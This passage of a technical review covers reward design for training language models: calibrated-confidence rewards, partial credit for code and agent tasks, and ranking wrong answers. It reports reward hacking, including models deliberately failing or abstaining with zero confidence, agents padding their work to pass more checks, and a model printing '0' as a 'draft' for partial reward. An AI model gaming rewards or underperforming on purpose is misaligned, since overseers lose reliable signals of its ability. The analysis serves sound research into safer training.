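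| Reward | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Bonus plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Bonus plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Bonus plus logarithmic, k = 1 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier with no bonus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At k = 2, accuracy on the altered HotpotQA fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, it fell to almost zero at every difficulty level. By the end of this training, the model sometimes wrote only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

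That reply looks like an ordinary abstention, and a reward with k = 2 makes giving up worthwhile below p = 0.5, the same threshold as an error penalty of L = 1. Someone who wanted abstentions could choose k to encourage them. The collapse on DeepMath also resembles the abstention trap, in which giving up spreads to questions the model could have answered. But the reward is the same for a made-up dose with a confidence of 0 as for "I don't know".

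Models don't always learn to fail deliberately when the reward gives them an incentive to. On BigMath and on the unaltered HotpotQA, k = 2 did almost no harm, and Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Damani and colleagues had also tried rewards that made deliberate failure worthwhile, but found no clear evidence of it. A trainer who sees no hacking on one dataset therefore can't assume that the reward is safe on another.

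### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards never pay for deliberate failure. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth functions, the reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

- c × f′(c) = −(1 − c) × g′(c), where the dash means the slope. A small change in an honest c then gains as much on right answers as it loses on wrong ones.
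- As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- As c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition rules out deliberate failure. An honest model's average reward is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). Its slope is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel under the first condition. Getting better at the task therefore never lowers the average reward as long as right answers earn at least as much as wrong ones at every confidence. The gap between them is smallest near c = 0, so checking there is enough. With a weighted Brier score, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, which gives the limit of k = 1.

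The logarithmic score fails because the reward for a right answer falls toward minus infinity as the stated confidence approaches 0. It becomes usable if its weight is small enough and the confidence is kept within limits. Tan and colleagues cut the weight to about 0.19, which makes the reward safe for confidences above 1/203, and accuracy stayed close to that of binary training.

RLCR never rewards a wrong answer more than a right one, but both earn 0 at zero confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, calls this tie a "safe failure" loophole. It closes the loophole with a margin, so that right answers earn at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0, whatever the confidence.

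The margin also addresses RLCR's weak reward for progress on hard problems. Raising the chance of solving one from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average binary reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's, because a model that honestly reports its chance of success, p, receives an average RLCR reward of p². With the margin, the same improvement adds at least 0.10.

*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) compares the model with an earlier version of itself instead. The model loses reward for failing a question it used to get right every time, and gains some for solving one it always used to fail. This penalizes deliberate failure on questions the model could reliably answer, but not on those it only sometimes got right.

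Among safe rewards, a trainer can still choose which kind of miscalibration to punish more. Tan and colleagues arrange the rewards on a spectrum. The binary reward is at one end and does not punish overconfidence. RLCR's reward is in the middle and punishes overstating and understating confidence equally. The rule from the previous section, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is at the other end and punishes overstating more. Families of rewards with an adjustable parameter cover the points in between. The trained models mostly followed this order, with overconfidence decreasing from the binary end to the other. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often broke the required answer format.

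More cautious rules seemed attractive for questions about doses, but they can lower accuracy. On DeepMath, the most cautious rule cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy problems and from 42% to 29% on hard ones, even though it meets all three conditions and is safe from hacking. One possible reason is that it gives so little reward for progress on hard problems. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance of success adds less than 0.02 to the reward.

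### Training the confidence without the answer

The simplest way to prevent deliberate failure is to stop the confidence reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3-8B answer a question first, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence that followed, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward was a logarithmic score with limits on the confidence c and no bonus for being right. Accuracy stayed at 63% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. When Tan and colleagues trained answers and confidence together on a logarithmic score with no bonus, accuracy fell to almost zero.

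The drawback is that the model doesn't get better at answering. A developer who also wants better answers has to train twice or keep the two rewards separate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) keeps them separate, on the grounds that joint training improves calibration but lowers accuracy. It also found that under ordinary GRPO, with no confidence reward, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the differences between its confidence levels nearly disappeared.

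The training algorithm can also undermine a proper score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two replies both predict it, one with 70% confidence and the other with 90%. Under RLCR's reward, the 90% reply scores 0.08 more than the other if the event happens and 0.32 less if it doesn't. It scores 0.04 less on average, so the reward favours the accurate confidence of 70%. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which makes both gaps the same size. Training then favours the 90% reply, because it scores higher seven times out of ten.

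*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this effect with a logarithmic reward on outcomes that depend partly on chance. GRPO produced highly overconfident models, while PPO and RLOO, which omit the division, produced well-calibrated ones. The problem is probably milder in maths, where some replies in a group are right and others wrong. Tan and colleagues left out the division in their experiments.

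### More than one confidence

Wu and colleagues wanted a model that adjusts to each user's tolerance for errors. They first put a random threshold t in every training prompt and gave each wrong answer a penalty of t/(1 − t). The model, Qwen3-4B, mostly failed to adjust to the threshold and refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They then trained it to state a confidence instead, so that software could withhold any answer with a confidence below t.

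On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, this model got 39.5% right with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 36.1% and 0.79 when trained with a binary reward. GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025, got 68% right but had an AUROC of only 0.71. A small model can therefore be better than a large one at spotting its own errors in the subject it was trained on.

The model also gave a confidence for each step of a solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Multiplying these confidences to get the total lets each one stay too high, since ten steps at 80% give a total of 11%. Using the lowest confidence as the total instead pushes the model to mark its weakest step. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the minimum. In a dosage calculation, the step confidences could help the user decide whether to check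 the patient's weight or the arithmetic.

Lee and Lee add an extra number, r, for the model's confidence in its reasoning. The model loses reward on a right answer when r differs from c, and on a wrong answer when r is high. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to RLCR. On unfamiliar subjects, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell from 0.20 under RLCR to 0.16, but its AUROC stayed at 0.54.

The unchanged AUROC suggests that the extra terms mainly lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. They also make the reward improper. If both terms have weight 1, a model that is right half the time does best by stating c = 0.4 and r = 0.2. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty on wrong answers, the calibration error was lowest, at 0.15, and the AUROC slipped to 0.53.

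A model can also give several answers, each with its own confidence. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. In medical diagnosis, where several conditions can fit the symptoms, the model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate replies from a model trained with RLCR. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the RLCR model. On programming problems, first-answer accuracy improved from 27% to 48%.

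This format shows which wrong answers the model considered, but the reward, like the ordinary Brier score, ignores how far off they are.

Puri and colleagues had hoped that training would stop the model from making its confidences in its three answers add up to 1. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, it still tended to do this, although the right answer was among the three only about 27% of the time. Its first answer had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR.

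### Knowledge of its limits, or a habit of hedging?

A lower calibration error could mean only that these models have learned to sound less sure. Binary training leaves models with stated confidences near 100%, so any general lowering of confidence reduces the error, whether or not a model gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. The AUROC is a better test, because lowering every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it. Unfamiliar subjects make the test harder, since the model can't rely on having learned which training questions are difficult.

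The table compares models before and after confidence training, tested on subjects the training did not cover. The rows for Lee and Lee show their results with RLCR. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of the calibration error.

| Study | Model and training data | Tested on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | six other sets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
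| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | five other sets | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | six other sets | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, maths | six other sets | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, trivia | medical exam questions | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, trivia | common-sense questions | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
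| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, maths | SimpleQA | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |

As the sceptic would predict, Lee and Lee found much lower calibration error but almost no improvement in sorting right answers from wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, sorting improved but calibration error did not. Overall, the models seem to learn something modest about their limits that carries over to new subjects. At an AUROC of 0.68, a wrong answer still ranks above a right one in about a third of comparisons.

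Wu and colleagues interpret their SimpleQA result as proof that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The AUROC supports this interpretation, but the model's level of confidence does not. The model got about 6% of the questions right, yet if nearly all its calibration error is overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 50%. A user who trusted every answer above 50% would be badly misled.

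Damani and colleagues found another sign of incomplete self-knowledge when they asked their model the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. On unfamiliar subjects it often did, though by less than with binary training.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes its model as going from "confidently wrong to being uncertain when wrong" after training. But the model also became more cautious when it was right, so the improvement came with some general hedging.

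Part of the trouble may be the way models state their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before this training, three models stated confidences below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies. As with abstentions, training can only reinforce what a model produces, and it pushes the model towards each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model kept choosing among a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

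To fix this, they teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reward training starts. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20% of the replies are right, the right ones get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1. The model learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't copy mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks and five methods of confidence training, this preparation improved calibration and AUROC at similar accuracy.

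Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives them instead of asking it to write a number. The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly rather than waiting for the model to write a better number. In their tests on maths and programming, written confidences clustered on a few values that right and wrong answers shared, even after RLCR, while the calculated ones spread over the full range and were better calibrated. This suggests that what looks like a habit of hedging is partly a failure of the written number to convey information the model has.

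## Partial credit for near-misses in code and agent tasks

Rewards for stated confidence give the wrong answers "55 mg, certain" and "500 mg, certain" the same score. To separate them, a trainer needs to measure how close each came to the correct answer. This is easier for programs than for, say, mathematical proofs, which somebody has to grade by judgment. Programmers check a program with a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs, so a trainer can count how many tests even a failed program passed.

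The pass rate, meaning the share of tests passed, measures how often a program is right but not how wrong it is when it fails. Suppose the dosage question becomes a programming task, in which the model writes a program to calculate the dose from a patient's weight, and the suite contains 20 test patients. One program gives every patient 10% too much and fails every test, so its pass rate is 0. Another is right for 19 patients but gives the last one, a small child, ten times the correct dose, and its pass rate is 0.95.

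### Four grades of program

Early work didn't count tests. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, gave each program one of four rewards:

- −1.0 if it doesn't compile
- −0.6 if it crashes
- −0.3 if it runs but fails at least one test
- +1.0 if it passes every test

This method ranks failures by how far the program got, but a program that fails one test gets the same score of −0.3 as one that fails them all.

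The method also subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. If the baseline program crashes, a program that runs but fails a test gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes the model more likely to write that program, even though it's wrong. Le and colleagues added the baseline to make the updates less noisy, and note that it also lets the model learn from imperfect programs that beat the baseline. Of the variants they compared, the one that left out the baseline and penalised all wrong programs had the worst results.

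Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, kept these grades and added a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × pass rate. They also penalised the line that caused an error. On the APPS benchmark, adding the pass-rate term to the grades and the line penalty raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 1.41% to 1.45%. The gain is so small, and the model so weak, that the result is little evidence of whether the pass-rate term helps.

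### A safe plan and a bold plan

Suppose a model can attack a problem in two ways. A safe plan always passes 70% of the tests and never all of them. It might be a brute-force search that works on small inputs and is too slow for large ones. A bold plan passes every test half the time and 20% of them otherwise. Here is what each plan earns on average:

| Reward | Safe plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
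| Binary | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pass rate squared | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Binary plus pass rate | 0.70 | 1.10 |

Training on the pass rate alone therefore pushes the model towards a plan that never produces a working program. Squaring the pass rate lowers the reward for partial success but keeps the reward for full success at 1, which is just enough to put the bold plan ahead here. *RefineRL* (2026) uses the square of the share of tests passed before the first failure. But if the safe plan passed 75% of the tests, its squared reward would be 0.56, and it would again score higher than the bold plan. Adding the binary reward gives the bold plan a much larger lead.

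A model learns nothing from a binary reward when every reply in a group fails, which is the argument for using the pass rate instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether the extra signal helps. They trained three models on programming problems, changing only the reward, and used both GRPO and RLOO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of unseen problems solved with one attempt and with 16.

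| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards did about equally well on two of the models, and the binary reward did better on Qwen3-4B. With 16 attempts, the binary reward did better on every model. This fits the safe-plan example, in which a bold plan almost always succeeds at least once in 16 tries and a safe plan never does, but the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

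In the first of these runs, the pass rate sped up early learning, but by the end the two rewards had led to the same outcome, solved or unsolved, on 97% of the training problems. The pass rate usually gave more detail than solved or unsolved. Among groups whose replies didn't all earn the same reward, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards.

Li and colleagues blame the direction of the updates. A brute-force program can pass most tests without being a step towards a correct one, while a program that needs one small fix may fail nearly all of them. When no reply in a group is fully right, the updates from the partly successful ones point in different directions and largely cancel out. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help consistently, nor did switching to a binary reward after the first third of training.

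Mistral had a similar experience with its reasoning models, according to *Magistral* (2025). With a pass-rate reward, it discarded only a third as much data because all the replies to a problem got the same reward. But the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, so Mistral went back to the binary reward.

### When most of the tests are easy

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the pass rate fails because it counts every test equally. They called a test easy if more than 80% of a model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of programming problems, over 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training. Training then made many of the remaining tests easy too.

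To see why this matters, write ρ for the share of replies that pass a given test. The mean reward of a group is the sum of each test's weight times its ρ, so a reply's advantage is

advantage = sum over tests of weight × (1 if passed, 0 if failed, minus ρ)

A test that every reply passes adds nothing. A test that 95% of replies pass adds only 0.05 of its weight for a pass but subtracts 0.95 for a failure. With enough such tests, failing a few easy ones can outweigh passing a hard one.

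One of the paper's examples has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of replies, and one hard test that only 20% pass. One reply passes 90 of the easy tests and the hard one, 91 in total. Replies pass 95.2 tests on average, so when the reward is the pass rate, this reply has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

The paper's method, VeRPO, changes the weights:

weight = e^(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ)

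N(ρ) = sum over all tests of e^(−(ρ − ρ′)² / 2σ²)

Here ρ′ is the pass rate of each test in turn. The numerator gives hard tests more weight, with α set to 2. N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests about as easy as this one, σ sets how similar their pass rates must be to count, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A hundred equally easy tests therefore have about the same combined weight as one such test. In the example, the reply's advantage becomes +0.53, while an otherwise identical reply that fails the hard test gets −0.14.

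The weights seem more debatable in another of the paper's examples, which has 100 easy tests and ten hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. VeRPO gives the second program three times the reward, but that program fails half the tests that nearly every other program passes, so it's hard to say which of the two is closer to working.

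VeRPO adds the advantage based on these weights to a separate advantage based on a binary reward for passing every test. The binary part shrinks by 5% for each attempt the model uses, which favours quick solutions.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, letting it revise each program up to three times after seeing the test results. Under the binary reward, between 60% and 70% of groups typically gave no signal. The pass rate reduced that share substantially, but models trained on it alone did worse than binary-trained ones on three of five benchmarks. VeRPO kept the share of groups without signal below 25% for most of training. This table shows the percentage of problems solved on Codeforces, a competition site, where ordinary binary training with GRPO reached 31.6%:

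| Partial credit | Without the binary part | With the binary part |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 |
| Pass rate | 29.4 | 35.8 |
| Hard tests weighted more, no division by N | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| VeRPO's full weights | 37.6 | 40.4 |

Adding the binary part moved the pass rate from below ordinary training to above it, as the safe-plan example suggests. VeRPO beat ordinary training by 8.83 points. The version without partial credit reached 34.7%, about three points above ordinary training, so partial credit can't account for those three points. Codeforces showed the largest gain, while the average gain over all the benchmarks was 3.1 points, or 1.3 when the model had only one attempt per problem.

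### Bug fixes that break other things

Easy tests are an even bigger problem when a model repairs existing software. Most tests in a real project check features that already work, and only a few check the requested change. Suppose there are 95 old tests and five new ones. An agent that changes nothing scores 0.95, while one that makes the requested change but breaks ten old tests scores 0.90. An agent trained on the pass rate can therefore learn to leave the code unchanged.

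*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such repairs. When the reward was the plain pass rate, performance soon collapsed. CodeLift's reward counts tests with identical results across all the attempted repairs as one test, and weights each such group in proportion to the share of distinct repairs that fail it. If the two agents above made the only attempts, the 85 tests that both pass would have zero weight. The ten broken tests and the five new ones would each have a group weight of 0.5, so the two repairs would tie.

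They also tried VeRPO's test weights. This table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and in the Python part of the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 12.2 |
| Binary | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| VeRPO's test weights | 34.5 | 19.5 |
| CodeLift | 38.3 | 20.2 |

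VeRPO's weights did no better than a binary reward on the first benchmark but clearly better on the second, so the gains on competition problems only partly carried over. CodeLift's lead isn't due to its weights alone. It also scores the unfinished repair whenever the agent stops to run its own tests, and credits the steps that led there even if later edits spoil the work. When Xu and colleagues added the same step-by-step credit to a simpler pass-rate reward, scores rose by 1.1 points on the first benchmark and 2.4 on the second.

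### Counting checks instead of averaging them

Agents that work for hours in a computer's command line can fail a task because of a small mistake. In one benchmark task, a model had to write a single file that runs as both Python and C. It wrote a correct file and tested it, but left the compiled test program in the folder. The checker required the folder to contain only the original file, so the model failed.

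Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter agent with credit for each check it passed:

reward = number of checks passed / 20

They reward the number of checks passed rather than the share because their harder tasks have more checks. Each check is worth 0.05, so passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, although the pass rate is the same. The median task has only four checks, so a complete solution to it earns 0.2. An agent can't choose its tasks, so this doesn't lead it to skip small ones, but it does give long tasks more influence on training. There is no bonus for finishing, so within any one task the safe plan still beats the bold one.

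Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks graded as solved or unsolved, from 49.4% to 64.0% at its best checkpoint. On a separate set of 100 harder tasks, the score rose from 28.3% to 38.0%. An earlier run with a binary reward improved the original model only from 43.8% to 47.2%. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of partial credit, though, because the runs also used different tasks and starting models, and the later run added a stabilising technique. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a matched comparison is still missing.

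The training algorithm also seems to have mattered. T1 used PPO with a critic, a second network that predicts the reward and so provides a baseline from a single attempt at each task. When the researchers used GRPO with the same tasks and reward, the agent scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 training steps. With PPO, it scored 56.2% after 10 steps.

### How models game partial credit

Rewarding an agent for each check it passes can also encourage it to keep working. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the T1 team saw agents prolong their work to pass more checks, and the number of steps grew uncontrollably. In the main run, the average rose from 10 to 21 steps during training and then levelled off. On the benchmark, the final agent took 94 steps per task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning. Some of the extra steps were probably useful, but on several unsolved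 tasks the agent took hundreds of steps and ran out of time.

A clearer case comes from *Agnostics* (2025), a project that trains models to write less common programming languages. *Agnostics* gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 for a Lua program that passed every test, and 0.2 for one that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The model learned to call its answer a "draft" and write a program that ignored the problem, for example by only printing "0". The average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward. The resulting models were worse at Lua than a model from the same project trained to write Fortran.

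Suppose a program scores 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for running but giving a wrong answer, and 0 for crashing. If an honest attempt passes with probability p and crashes with probability q, its average score is p + 0.2 × (1 − p − q). Giving up and printing "0" always scores 0.2, which is better than the honest attempt's average when q is more than four times p. This is likely in a programming language that the model writes poorly.

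*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a reward that creates a stronger incentive of this kind. A program receives 0.2 in total if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. A model that passes every test three times in ten, and otherwise writes valid code that crashes, averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is less than the 0.6 it would get by always printing "0".

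### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In one experiment from the 1990s, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received a bonus whenever it moved closer. It received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed this case in 1999 and worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state of the task a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pays the change in potential at each step:

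bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, which is usually 1 for language models. Riding in a circle then earns nothing, because the bonus for approaching the goal is lost on the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this method, potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other bonus that depends only on the states and the action between them changes the best policy in at least one task.

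The proof requires the potential to be zero when the task ends. Suppose an agent's potential is its pass rate so far, and the agent also earns a binary reward at the end. Under the safe plan, the agent gains 0.7 while working and loses 0.7 when it stops, for a total of 0. Under the bold plan, the bonuses also cancel out, leaving an average binary reward of 0.5.

Partial credit for a failed final answer is not subtracted later. An agent that passes 70% of the tests keeps its 0.7, so its total reward depends on how it failed. This does no harm if the model can reliably pass every test, because that still earns the highest reward, but it matters when success is uncertain. Suppose the total reward is the binary reward plus the pass rate. A bolder plan that solves the problem one time in ten and otherwise passes no tests earns 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 on average, while the safe plan earns 0.7.

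Potential-based shaping can't replace partial credit when a model writes its whole answer before it is graded. The bonuses add the same constant to every reply's reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If all the replies fail, the advantages are still zero. For the model to learn from that group, the trainer has to reward some failures more than others, which may favour the wrong plan. In long agent tasks, shaping could show earlier which steps made progress, but T1 doesn't use it and gives its whole reward at the end.

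A trainer can limit the risk by giving partial credit a small weight. If partial credit is a tenth of the pass rate, the one-in-ten plan earns 0.11 and the safe plan 0.07, which restores the right order. But when no reply in a group is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the small weight, just as it cancels the size of an error penalty. VeRPO leaves the division out, and putting it back lowered its Codeforces score from 40.4% to 38.1%.

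## Comparing wrong answers with one another

When a model gets every attempt at a hard question wrong, it learns nothing from a binary reward. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight replies has a 66% chance of containing no right answer, and a group of sixteen has a 44% chance.

Groups of replies with no right answer waste a lot of computing. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems with a group of 16 replies to each. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35% at the end. Larger groups help, but not with every problem. Bay and Yearick found that the same model had failed all 64 attempts at 4% of the 215,608 maths problems in the Big-Math collection.

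Any reward that ranks the failures restores a signal. Suppose the model answers the dosage question with only replies B to E. With the same invented rewards as before, their advantages are:

| Reply | Right or wrong | By distance | By confidence | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: "55 mg, certain" | 0 | +0.68 | −0.38 | +0.25 |
| C: "500 mg, certain" | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.55 |
| D: "500 mg, but I doubt it" | 0 | −0.23 | +0.13 | −0.15 |
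| E: "I don't know" | 0 | −0.23 | +0.63 | +0.45 |

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so when every reply is wrong, a ranking can't give one reply a negative advantage without giving another a positive one. The trainer has to decide which wrong replies to encourage.

### Discarding the group or sampling more

A trainer can avoid that decision by discarding the group. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong replies. Its developers added this step last, after four other changes. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five. But the step also discards groups in which every reply is right, and these become common as a model improves, so the gain doesn't show how much the all-wrong groups matter. In a simulation by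 Bay and Yearick, this kind of filtering needed 3.5 times as many samples.

Discarding also removes the problems that the model has most to learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this, arguing that it biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives hard problems more attempts. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 64 cuts the chance of an all-wrong group from 66% to 4%. *LEEPS* (2026) saves computation by choosing problems likely to produce a mixed group before the model attempts them, but it presumably still skips problems that the model always fails.

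Having fewer groups without a training signal doesn't guarantee a better model. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide when to act and when to abstain. Using larger groups and sampling more randomly cut the number of such groups by a factor of five to ten, but performance on 60 test items levelled off no higher than before.

For long agent tasks, *TRCA* (2026) grades the steps as well as the outcome, so when every attempt at a task fails, the step grades supply most of the training signal. This works only if the grader can recognise a good step in a failed attempt.

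### Ranking mistakes by how likely they are

Feng and colleagues keep the all-wrong groups and need no extra grader. They rank wrong replies by the probability the model gives to their text, and penalise the most probable ones most. They call this probability confidence, but it differs from the stated confidence c, because a model can give a high probability to a reply that expresses doubt, such as "500 mg, but I doubt it".

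LENS treats the model as a predictor of which answers are right. If a question has two right answers, an ideal model would write each of them half the time, so doubling the model's probability for an answer gives the predicted chance that the answer is right. Fitting these predictions to the checker's marks raises the probability of right answers, as usual, but also penalizes wrong answers, with a penalty that grows with their probability.

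In a group of G replies with no right answer, the reward becomes

reward = −(1/G) × q / (2 × q_max − q)

Here q is the average probability of the pieces of text in the reply (a geometric mean, so that long replies don't automatically look improbable), and q_max is the highest q in the group. Suppose four wrong replies have q values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Their rewards are −0.25, −0.20, −0.125 and −0.125, and their advantages are −0.075, −0.025, +0.05 and +0.05. Feng and colleagues treat this as a weak signal and give it a quarter of the weight of the signal from mixed groups.

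With this method, Llama-3.1-8B solved 56.6% of problems on the MATH benchmark in one attempt, compared with 54.1% with ordinary GRPO. With 16 attempts, it solved 75.3%, compared with 72.7%. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, and both models gained most on the harder problems. These figures are averages over two runs. The main comparison is with GRPO, which gets no training signal from groups where every answer is wrong. A comparison with DAPO, which replaces such groups, would also help a trainer decide what to do with them.

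Making improbable mistakes more likely may help because it moves a model away from the faulty reasoning behind its most common mistake. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, on 94% of the problems it examined, two replies with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a basic reasoning error than two replies with different wrong answers. Models also improved on more of the problems where their initial wrong answers were varied, even among problems they had never solved before training.

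LENS takes no account of how bad a mistake is. If "55 mg" is the model's most common wrong answer and "500 mg" a rare one, LENS makes the first less likely and the second more likely. That may be an acceptable way to explore a maths problem, where only the final answer matters, but it would be a poor way to train a model that gives medical advice, where some mistakes are much worse than others.

### Rewarding the least bad failure

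The risk of encouraging failures is greater when the trainer uses graded rewards throughout, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge answers. The model reads a problem with two proposed solutions, one right and one wrong, and rates each −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depends on how far it rates the right solution above the wrong one:

| Rating of the right solution minus rating of the wrong one | Reward |
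|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −1 or −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | −2 |

This is close to OpenAI's five-step order without the abstention, since a hedged wrong verdict costs less than a confident one.

In one example, the model rated the right solution −1 and the wrong one 1, and its reply earned a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so this failed reply had an advantage of +0.125. A group of eight has that mean if, for example, seven replies earn −1 and one earns −2. Training would then make seven of the eight replies more likely, even though none picked the right solution. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all replies were failures with a positive advantage.

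CoRPO changes only the baseline:

baseline = the group's mean reward or 0, whichever is higher

The reply in the example now has an advantage of −1, and a reply that earned −2 has an advantage of −2. The ranking still affects the size of the penalty, but no failure gets a positive advantage. Once a group's mean rises above 0, the method is the same as GRPO.

Garg and colleagues trained one pair of models to judge code and another to judge maths, then tested each pair on both subjects. The table gives the percentage of test items judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts, with the average over the 16 attempts in brackets.

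| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 87.8 (67.1) | 87.2 (65.5) |
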